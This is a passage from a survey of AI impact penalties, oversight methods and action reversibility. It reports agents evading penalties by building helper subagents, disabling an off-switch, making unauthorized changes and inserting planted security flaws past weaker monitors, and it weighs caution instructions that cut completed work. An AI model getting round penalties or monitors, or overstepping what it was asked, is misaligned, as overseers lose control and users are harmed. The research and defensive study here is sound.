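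The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it is three moves from the red button. With the same discount of 0.9, its auxiliary value is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Stepping into a teleporter would raise the value to 0.9. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the whole corridor, staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

Now suppose it can build a second robot from parts lying nearby.

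1. The first robot assembles the helper without moving, so its auxiliary value stays at 0.729.
2. It gives the helper a conditional program. If the first robot heads for the red button, the helper ensures that it arrives exactly as soon as it would have alone. Otherwise the helper does whatever best achieves the original task.
3. It switches the helper on. The formula for auxiliary value assumes that the first robot will now pursue the red button as well as it can. Under that assumption the helper keeps the value at 0.729, so the penalty is zero.
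4. The first robot does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing matches its baseline exactly and never incurs a penalty.
5. The helper walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button.

Pressing the button earns the task reward, whichever robot does it. Building the helper is worthwhile if walking would take at least three turns longer than building. Doing so gives a robot the power to teleport, which the designers wanted to prevent.

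Krakovna replied to Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) that inaction rollouts simulate what the helper will do, so a designer could choose auxiliary goals that any helper would affect, such as being in any state other than the one just before its creation. Armstrong answered that rollouts only replace a ban on being able to do something with a ban on doing it, so a helper that may not press the red button may still learn to teleport. He added that creating a helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than the other ways of getting something useful done.

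How much protection remains depends on the measure and the baseline.

| What the penalty measures | Inaction at each step, without rollouts | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty | Fails | Holds |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities, as in relative reachability | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities, which AUP also penalizes | Fails | Mostly fails |

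When the baseline is inaction from the start, Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty still works because a changed stock price counts as a change whichever robot caused it. A penalty on losses also works because it applies when a helper leaves the first agent weaker. A penalty on gains fails if the helper ignores the first agent's orders, since the helper's power then adds nothing to what the first agent could achieve. In the teleporter example, the helper could even take the first robot apart.

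AUP penalizes both gains and losses in ability, so the helper has to keep the first agent's abilities constant. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in one's pocket while carrying a bank card. In the extreme version, a powerful helper encloses the first agent and promises to obey certain orders that the agent will never give.

Fixing this by counting the helper's abilities as the agent's own requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling toward the blue button would do the same job as a helper with a fixed program, and it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could do under another policy. Nayebi's proposal that subagents inherit the agent's scores has the same problem.

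### Turner's revised penalty

Turner called this the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement, and soon proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent might hide a gain in its ability to reach a red button, but it seems much harder to hide a gain in its ability to do the task while still benefiting from it. The revised penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')\mid \varnothing]\bigr)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)} .$$

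$V_R(s)$ is the most task reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onward, and $s'$ is the state after the next step. $Q_R(s,\varnothing)$ is the most it could collect if it did nothing for one step first. The numerator is how much more future reward the agent could collect by taking action $a$ instead of doing nothing, and the denominator is the reward it would lose by doing nothing for one step.

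For example, suppose an agent makes paperclips and could still make 10 after an idle step. It can run its machine, which makes 4 now and leaves 10 for later, or seize another factory, which makes none now and leaves 14 for later. Ignoring discounting, both plans yield 14, so an idle step loses 4. Running the machine incurs no penalty, because the number the agent can make later stays at 10. Seizing the factory raises that number to 14 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda \times 4/4 = \lambda$.

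Armstrong found a way around this version too. The agent programs the helper so that finishing it on schedule is worth no more than pausing for a turn. If the helper is finished on time, it holds the agent back for one turn before starting work, but if it is finished late, it starts at once. Each step of construction then looks no better than doing nothing, and once the helper is built, the agent can do nothing forever.

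Krakovna objected to basing the revised penalty on the agent's own reward, since designers need a penalty because that reward is usually a poor guide to what people want. If the task reward ignores vases, an agent using the revised penalty has no reason to avoid breaking one. Turner agreed that the revision was unsuitable for everyday side effects and had meant it for very capable agents that might seize power.

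### Choosing the settings without knowing human values

Lindner and colleagues argue that a designer can't set a penalty's baseline, measure or weight well without deciding which effects are bad. Their main example is an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for output and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction yields a kilogram of poison per batch and another yields ten kilograms of oxygen, the penalty favors the poison. Changing the weight wouldn't fix this, because the penalty measures mass rather than harm. A lower weight would still favor the poison, and a high enough one would shut the plant down. The penalty would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

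AUP can distinguish good effects from bad ones if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect the difference. But the designer then has to describe what people value in every situation the agent might meet, and the main attraction of an impact penalty was avoiding that work.

Chaotic systems make it harder to measure impact against a baseline of inaction. Small actions change the weather, so the world after any action soon differs in countless details from the world after inaction. The measure doesn't distinguish a hurricane from a slightly different breeze, so a high penalty weight stops the agent from acting at all, and a low one lets it cause real harm. The problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because they foresee more of the differences.

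Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances the agent did not cause, instead of comparing two exact futures. That would revive Armstrong and Levinstein's approach, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version in 2021.

The weight also has to convert units, such as kilograms of waste into points of reward. One idea from the paper is that the agent could treat a high penalty as a signal to ask a person what to do, which avoids relying on an exact weight.

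### The 2019 debate and Turner's answer

In 2019 Turner asked readers of the online forum LessWrong for the *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Daniel Filan answered that any computer doing important work changes the movement of air, then the weather, and eventually who meets whom and which children are born. To ignore the right changes, a measure would need a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Building that description might take as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, which would make the penalty unnecessary. Filan called this an impression more than a belief.

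Krakovna was similarly concerned that an impact measure might mostly track things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, and that telling the agent to ignore effects it can't predict might encourage it to cause such effects on purpose. But in reply to Filan's conclusion, Krakovna argued that an impact measure can be useful even if it depends on human values, as long as it is easier to build than a full account of them. One existing method inferred what to leave alone from how people had arranged a room.

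Rohin Shah, quoted in the same discussion, expected a strong trade-off between being useful and both being independent of human values and preventing every catastrophe. Wei Dai noted that AUP seemed to aim only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that met this aim could still do a lot of lesser damage, so it would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs such as inventing a better widget.

In reply, Turner accepts the narrower aim. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020) proposes that badly chosen goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. If so, an agent that doesn't gain power should rarely cause a catastrophe. Turner also expected catastrophic plans to require far more power than reasonable ones, perhaps ten times as much. If he was right, designers who started with a heavy penalty and slowly lowered it would get reasonable plans before catastrophic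 ones.

A tenfold difference in impact protects people only if a catastrophe earns the agent less than ten times as much reward as a reasonable plan. Suppose a reasonable plan earns 1 and has a measured impact of 1, while a catastrophic plan earns 5 and has an impact of 10. As $\lambda$ falls, the reasonable plan becomes worthwhile at 1, and the catastrophic plan overtakes it only at about 0.44. If the catastrophic plan earned 20, it would become worthwhile at 2, before the reasonable one. The task reward therefore needs a limit. The impact measure must also detect the power the agent gains, and according to the subagent argument, it may not.

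The conjecture also has exceptions. One that Turner lists is a goal that values harm for its own sake. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and lets one escape. The resulting pandemic could kill most people without giving the AI any power. Paul Christiano expected a slower failure, in which people rely on AI systems in a world they understand less and less, and no single action stands out as high-impact.

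In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner argues that preventing an agent from seizing power may not require a detailed account of human values, but that fully addressing ordinary side effects would. A vase on the other side of the planet hardly affects what the agent could achieve, so AUP would not penalize the agent for breaking it. The case for using AUP to prevent takeovers is therefore stronger than the case for using it to protect the files, accounts and customers that a working software agent might harm.

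### Which failures have a counterpart in robots

Offsetting and interference have no counterpart under a robot arm's energy cap, because the arm gets no closer to compliance by undoing its own work or blocking someone else's. Checking compliance only requires comparing the arm's current energy with a set limit, not estimating what would have happened if the arm had stayed still. The limit can change when a person comes near, but the arm's past actions don't shift it the way an agent's past actions shift a stepwise baseline.

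An energy limit and a one-step comparison can both miss delayed harm. A robot arm can stay under its energy cap while placing a heavy pan on the edge of a shelf, and the pan may fall on someone an hour later.

Delegation works differently for a robot arm than for an AI agent. A robot arm can't shed its kinetic energy by handing the job to a second arm. It still has to brake, and the second arm has its own kinetic energy, subject to its own cap. If the first arm throws a wrench, the wrench's energy comes through the arm's motors, so an energy tank would deduct it.

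The closest physical equivalent to Armstrong's helper is a robot arm pressing the start button of a hydraulic press. The press draws its own power, so a limit on the arm doesn't cover it. A safety engineer can find the press on the factory floor and put a guard on it, but a software agent can start a helper that nobody knew about. An operator can restrict helpers by making them share the first agent's permissions and budget, but this doesn't close the loophole in the penalty.

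## Experiments with impact penalties

Most of the failures described so far come from thought experiments about agents that optimize their scores perfectly. Researchers have also run real agents under impact penalties, first in tiny simulated worlds and more recently with language models that write software.

### Grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five small grid worlds. At each step the agent could move one square or do nothing, and each attempt lasted at most 20 steps. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. Each world contained one side effect that the reward did not cover.

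The team tested the full version of AUP, which uses the stepwise inaction baseline and simulates several steps ahead. They compared it with an agent that had no penalty, with relative reachability, and with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice.

| World | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck | No penalty |
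| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | No penalty, relative reachability, AUP without simulation, AUP with the starting-state baseline, AUP that counts only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability, AUP with inaction from the start |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

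Full AUP avoided the side effect in all five worlds. In the Correction world, the agent let itself be shut down because it could not reach the goal without disabling the off switch.

The comparison mostly tests baselines and penalty types, and it does not settle whether goals or states measure impact better. Relative reachability failed in the Offset world because of its inaction baseline, and in the Correction world because avoiding shutdown makes no state harder to reach. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains.

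Five random auxiliary goals, instead of the usual 30, were enough to protect the crate, although none of them described it. This supports the idea that many different goals depend on the same things. The agent stopped finishing its task whenever the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. It therefore received the full penalty of $\lambda$, while the reward for the task was only 1.

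Each world isolates one problem that researchers had already described. The results therefore confirm the reasoning behind AUP, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a world with many side effects at once.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced larger test worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. Small disturbances can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in worlds this large and changeable.

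Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked areas in three tasks and for removing red cells in the fourth. The worlds also contained patterns of green cells that had no effect on the reward. The side-effect score measured the difference between the green cells at the end and how they would have developed without the agent.

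Learning values for many random goals would have taken far too much data in worlds with billions of states, so the team used a single auxiliary goal. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large, a goal the team did not design to relate to green cells.

The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then trained on the real task, for 3.9 million steps in most cases, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

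| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build gray cells among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Agents given a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, did better than AUP agents on side effects in two of the tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing, they usually earned none. The cruder penalty penalizes the agent for changes it didn't make, and it treats moving a crate like any other change, even if the agent could easily move it back.

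AUP's benefit varied widely between runs and settings. In a second set of runs on the easy building task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 28 percent. With a final penalty weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving entirely. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one, which surprised the team because extra goals had helped in the grid worlds.

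The main comparison also tested agents in the same eight worlds they had trained in. When every attempt took place in a new world, agents trained with AUP still caused fewer side effects than agents trained without a penalty. But the penalty shapes only the finished policy, so an agent can still break things while it is learning.

### Side effects in language-model agents

A SafeLife agent has no information about which patterns people care about. Recent tests suggest that language models often fail to avoid unwanted side effects without a penalty, even though learning from human writing might have helped them do so.

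*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) contains 150 harmless requests for shell scripts, worded so that an agent is likely to cause damage while carrying them out. One request is for a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without duplicating them if someone runs it again. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the first file, which the user hadn't asked it to change.

Four strong models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed an average of 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without causing the damage that the task was designed to detect. The team kept only requests on which weaker models had already caused damage, so the figures show that the stronger models often made the same mistakes but do not describe ordinary work.

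*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on more ordinary work: 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It compared every change an agent made with the changes the request authorized. Agents made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. For example, some agents replied to a customer's complaint as asked, but then commented on an internal ticket too.

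The rate was 38.8 percent when the request was ambiguous and 8.4 percent when it was clear. Across models, it ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, even though these two achieved the user's goal about equally often.

The study also measured how instructions to be cautious affect the amount of work completed. On 115 of the tasks, three models received an extra instruction, either to ask before sending anything outside the organization or changing anything the user hadn't named, or to list all intended changes before making them. The study counts the 45 ambiguous tasks as achieved whatever the agent does, so any loss of completed work can appear only in the 70 clear requests. Each cell below gives the share of all 115 runs with an unauthorized change, followed by the number of clear requests completed.

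| Model | No extra instruction | Ask first | List changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, 65 of 70 | 5.2%, 46 of 70 | 13.0%, 60 of 70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, 63 of 70 | 12.2%, 47 of 70 | 20.0%, 55 of 70 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, 67 of 70 | 7.0%, 52 of 70 | 13.0%, 65 of 70 |

Asking first prevented between half and three-quarters of the unauthorized changes, but each model completed at least 15 fewer of the 70 clear requests. Some of that loss is only delay, because the test ended when the agent asked a question that a real user could have answered. Both instructions were only text in the prompt, and nothing outside the model enforced them.

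A penalty can instead change the model during training. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model on command-line tasks and subtracted reward whenever a fixed set of rules flagged a command as destructive. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model solved 9.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 12.2 percent without the penalty, a difference within the variation between training runs. It also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not just become passive. But both versions failed most of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about how a penalty would affect a capable agent.

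When Li and Shi removed the task reward and left only a penalty, success fell to zero in every training run, because the surest way to avoid the penalty is to do nothing. They recommend penalizing specific bad actions and giving credit for the permitted alternative, but never penalizing a lack of progress. With their penalty, someone has to list the bad actions in advance, which AUP was meant to avoid.

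### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP for deployed language-model agents. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, chooses among the actions the agent proposes, without retraining the agent. To choose, it uses scores from other models, called overseers, in place of AUP's auxiliary goals. The overseers can be weaker than the agent.

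At each step the agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious default, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Every overseer scores every option, and the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\bigr| ,$$

where $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$ and $a_0$ is the default. The system then takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own score. As in AUP, gains count as well as losses, so an action that the overseers consider better than the default also incurs a penalty.

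AUP's designers had to pick the weight $\lambda$ in advance. Here it changes after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha) .$$

The loss $\ell_t$ measures how bad the last action was, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will accept, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight moves. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.3, and the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe step. A violation then raises the weight by 0.285, and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe steps cancel one violation, so the weight stays level when one step in 20 is a violation.

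Lindner and colleagues point out that a penalty weight can be understood as implying a constraint. With this method, the designer states the constraint directly, and the update rule searches for the weight.

Overman and Bayati prove an upper limit on the average loss. Let $L_n$ be the average loss over the first $n$ steps. Adding up all the updates gives

$$L_n - \alpha = \frac{\lambda_n-\lambda_0}{\eta\,n} ,$$

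so the average can exceed the target only if the weight has risen. The weight cannot rise forever. Let $\bar\lambda$ be the weight at which the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so that the system always takes the default. The default causes no loss, so the weight stops rising once it reaches $\bar\lambda$, and a single update can carry it past that point by at most $\eta$. Therefore

$$L_n \le \alpha + \frac1n\left(1 + \frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}\right) .$$

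The last term shrinks toward zero as the agent takes more steps. The proof makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

It assumes that a harmless default is always available, that the overseers' scores for every other action differ at least slightly from their scores for the default, and that someone observes the true loss right after each step. Late reports and random errors each add a term that fades over time, but a consistent error in the reported loss can raise the limit permanently.

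The guarantee becomes useful sooner with better overseers. Suppose the agent never scores an action more than 1 point above the default, and the overseers' scores always differ by at least 0.5 in total. Then $\bar\lambda$ is at most 2. If the weight starts at zero and $\eta$ is 0.3, the proof limits the average loss after 300 steps to 7.6 percent, against a target of 5 percent. If the difference can be as small as 0.05, $\bar\lambda$ could be 20 and the limit would be 27.6 percent.

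### Results on coding tasks

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of tasks in which an agent fixes a reported bug or adds a feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. With probability one half, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the highest-effort patch. They never gave this instruction for the lowest-effort patch, which served as the cautious default.

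Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. Each copy received only the problem, the patch and four random project files, with no guidance on what kind of flaw to look for. The agent's usefulness score was the number of turns it had spent on the patch, so without a penalty the system always chose the high-effort version.

| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
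|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets and never exceeded one by more than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers asked for a flaw in about half of the high-effort patches, so the 55 percent figure mostly reflects the experiment's design and is not an estimate of how often coding agents sabotage their work.

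A 5 percent target cut the number of tasks the system solved from 87 to 43, compared with 36 if it always chose the default. With the target, the system solved seven more tasks than the default but let through 15 flawed patches. The count of solved tasks also includes any flawed patch that passed the project's tests. For a company that could not accept a single such flaw, always choosing the default would have been better.

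Much of this lost usefulness comes from overseers that cannot distinguish good patches from bad ones. In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers planted flaws in about 30 percent of the top-scoring patches. With a 5 percent target, the system fell back on the default in 66.5 percent of the tasks, so in more than a third of all tasks it gave up a more useful patch that had no planted flaw. A robot arm that must obey the face limit everywhere loses speed for a similar reason.

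Results stayed near the targets under several changes. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and a 5 percent target, the rate of flawed patches was 7.1 percent with one overseer and 4.7 percent with ten. In another test, the share of tasks with a planted flaw rose from 20 to 80 percent partway through and later fell back. While the share was high, the method let through 6.1 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for a majority vote among the overseers with a threshold that also adapted.

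Overman and Bayati also compared a changing weight with AUP's fixed one, in a grid world where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. The two agents harmed animals in nearly the same share of steps (22.9 and 22.5 percent), but the one with the changing weight earned a total reward of 70 instead of 62. In one winter run of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed weight once waited 33 steps in a row, although there were few animals to protect.

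### Results in text games

A bad choice in one coding task had no effect on the next. Overman and Bayati also used two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played for 100 steps at a time, and five copies of Haiku 4.5 each checked for one kind of wrongdoing. Violations are per 100 steps, and rewards are averages over ten runs.

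| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0 | 35.0 | 0 | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2 | 39.5 | 6.1 | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9 | 49.0 | 8.2 | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7 | 55.5 | 12.0 | 343 |
| No limit | 21.5 | 54.0 | 30.0 | 435 |

Caution reduced the agent's reward much less in these games than in the coding tasks. With a 10 percent target, the agent kept about 91 percent of its reward in the first game and 76 percent in the second. In the first game, honest play often earned as much as dishonest play.

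The zeros for the default are true by definition, because the default was whichever action had the fewest violations and the researchers counted only violations beyond that minimum. Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so the results depend on its judgment as well as on the overseers'.

### Why an average rate is unlike a collision limit

A robot's energy limit applies to every contact, whereas a 5 percent target applies only to the average over many steps. The update rule lowers the weight after each safe step, even if the next proposal is dangerous. If the agent keeps proposing harmful actions that it scores highly, the weight falls until the agent carries one out. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement systems that check each action for such risks.

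The loss also has a maximum of 1. In the coding experiment, every flawed patch counted as 1, however much damage it could have done. Unlike a robot's force limit, that figure is not based on any measurement of harm.

The method still allows some violations when the target is zero, so it isn't a hard limit. The weight then never falls, and multiplying the guarantee by the number of steps gives a total loss of at most $(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1$. With the earlier figures of 2 for $\bar\lambda$ and 0.3 for $\eta$, this allows up to seven complete violations before the weight is high enough to prevent them. Starting the weight at $\bar\lambda$ prevents these violations, but then the agent never does anything except the default.

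The method also learns only from violations that someone notices. In the coding experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw, but an operator would have to detect such flaws. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI models as judges of other agents' long computer tasks. The best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labeled 24.1 percent of the bad side effects, compared with 77.7 percent of critical mistakes. It may have recognized some of the other side effects as errors of another kind. But if a judge reported only one violation in four, a system with a 5 percent target could settle at a true violation rate of 20 percent while recording only 5 percent.

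## Experiments on undoing an agent's actions

Calibrated Collective Oversight lets some violations through, and how much they matter depends partly on whether someone can undo them. An operator could let an agent take reversible actions freely and require approval for the rest, but would need to know beforehand whether an undo exists and whether it will work.

### Five classes of action

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort AI agents' actions into five classes, with examples from their own list of tools.

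| Class | What can be restored | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading from a database | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Saving a version of a project in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | An acceptable equivalent, at a limited and known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
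| R3, hard to recover | The earlier state, but only with human help or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing reliable | Running a command that changes a database | Never act without authorization |

Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full. The principal (the person or account whose authority the recovery relies on) must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A payment log can meet the first requirement but not the second, because getting the money back requires the recipient's cooperation.

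An action's class therefore depends on the system around it. Editing a private file counts as R1 if the operator's system confirms beforehand that it has saved a copy. Otherwise, the edit is put in a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi's software checks for that confirmation but doesn't make the copy itself.

### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 62.1 percent of the tools in R0, 5.8 percent in R1, 3.4 percent in R2, 7.3 percent in R3 and 21.5 percent in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything do so irreversibly. The figures don't measure how often working agents do something irreversible, because they count each tool once however often it is used. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance.

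Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. The ratings matched the labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. This is not an independent check, and the match rate doesn't measure accuracy because neither set of judgments is known to be right. The match rate also understates overall agreement, because the sample included every tool from the two smallest classes. Weighting each class by its share of the list raises the rate to about 74 percent.

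The disagreement is worst for tools labeled restorable, the class that matters most to an undo policy. Sufi kept one of these 31 tools in that class and moved the other 30 higher. Some of the differences arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification to outsiders counts as disclosure.

### The approval burden

To see what a policy based on these classes would do, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action.

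Their guard would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule requiring approval before any change would have done so in 18. The guard does better because, once an agent has read any data, it treats every call that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, since an agent can hide private data in the address it requests. All 11 extra cases depend on treating these calls as irreversible.

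A rule that required approval for every call would also score 29 out of 29, so the score means little without a count of the approvals required in harmless runs. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run and once in every five calls. The simple rule would have required it 1,895 times. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished under the guard without needing approval.

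Saving copies of files before changing them hardly helped. In simulation, it made 15 file changes reversible, but only one of them was in a harmless run, so the total number of requests fell from 1,904 to 1,903.

No person took part in the replay, so it can't show whether someone would have refused the harmful action or approved it along with all the harmless ones. It also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

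### Restorations that erase other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo methods work, using small made-up files and databases. Most worked when nothing had changed since the agent acted, but several destroyed a colleague's work when something had changed.

| Agent's action | Undo method | Nobody has worked since | A colleague has worked since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a text file | Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's edit |
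| Saves a version in Git | Step back one version | Restores the project | Drops the colleague's version from the branch and keeps the agent's |
| Creates a table in SQLite, a small database system | Delete the table | Restores the database | Erases the row the colleague added |
| Changes a row in SQLite | Write the old value back, unless the row has changed again | Restores the row | Keeps the colleague's work, but leaves the agent's change in place if both changed the same row |

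The failure is easiest to miss with the deleted table, because the database afterward looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. A test that compares the two states would pass even though the colleague's row is gone. A useful test has to check both that the agent's change is gone and that everyone else's later work remains.

Safer methods check for later changes before undoing anything. One compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's edit. It preserved the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when both were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. The researchers ran every step in sequence, so they did not test what happens if a colleague saves a change during an undo.

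The tests also showed an exception to one of the R1 labels. Saving a version in Git is supposed to be restorable, but if the agent saves one while a merge of two lines of work is pending, the documented undo loses Git's record of the merge.

A tool's name reveals little about whether its action can be undone. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened a closed browser tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three browsers, while a page that saved every keystroke locally recovered the draft in all three. They chose their cases to test specific claims, so the results show that these failures happen but not how common they are.

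### Compensating for an action

Many actions have no exact inverse but do have a remedy, such as canceling a hotel booking for a fee. Database researchers worked out a method for these cases in the 1980s, called a saga, and Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for language-model agents. The system pairs each step $T_i$ with a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, it runs

$$C_{j-1},\; C_{j-2},\; \dots,\; C_1 ,$$

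so that it undoes the latest completed step first. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel and then can't get a train, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning puzzles, such as rearranging a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Claude 3.7, working alone, produced a new schedule that left a turkey in the oven with nobody at home. SagaLLM kept the constraints in an outside record and checked new plans against them. The experiments are relevant to whether an agent keeps track of its commitments, but they involved no real bookings, so they don't show how often a cancellation would succeed or what it would cost.

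Compensation also assumes that the agent knows which steps took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a server carries out a request but its confirmation is lost. Two small models completed 83.5 percent of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53 percent of trials.

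An agent can reliably prevent duplicate actions by attaching a unique key to each request, but only if the server recognizes the keys and ignores repeats. On the three test services that recognized such keys, duplicates fell to zero. The confirmation of a compensating step can also be lost, so *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats a timeout during compensation as a new uncertainty to resolve, not as a completed rollback.

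Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to choose between pairs of plans for repairing damage an agent had done. Overall, participants favored quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when a repair works, people may therefore disagree about whether it is the "acceptable equivalent" that class R2 requires.

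### Looking for an undo before acting

An agent's operator can also require a plausible undo before allowing an action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this from a handwritten list of how each tool's effects can be reversed. It scores each undo step $u$ as follows:

- An exact inverse scores $w$, the list author's confidence in the entry, between 0 and 1.
- An undo that works only under some condition scores $w$ if the condition holds, and otherwise 0.
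- A compensation scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents what it fails to recover, such as a fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that has effects outside the system, scores 0.

The score of a whole undo sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

The gate blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a cancellation with $w = 0.95$ and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, so the gate would allow the original booking. With a loss of 0.2, the cancellation scores 0.76 and the gate would block the booking.

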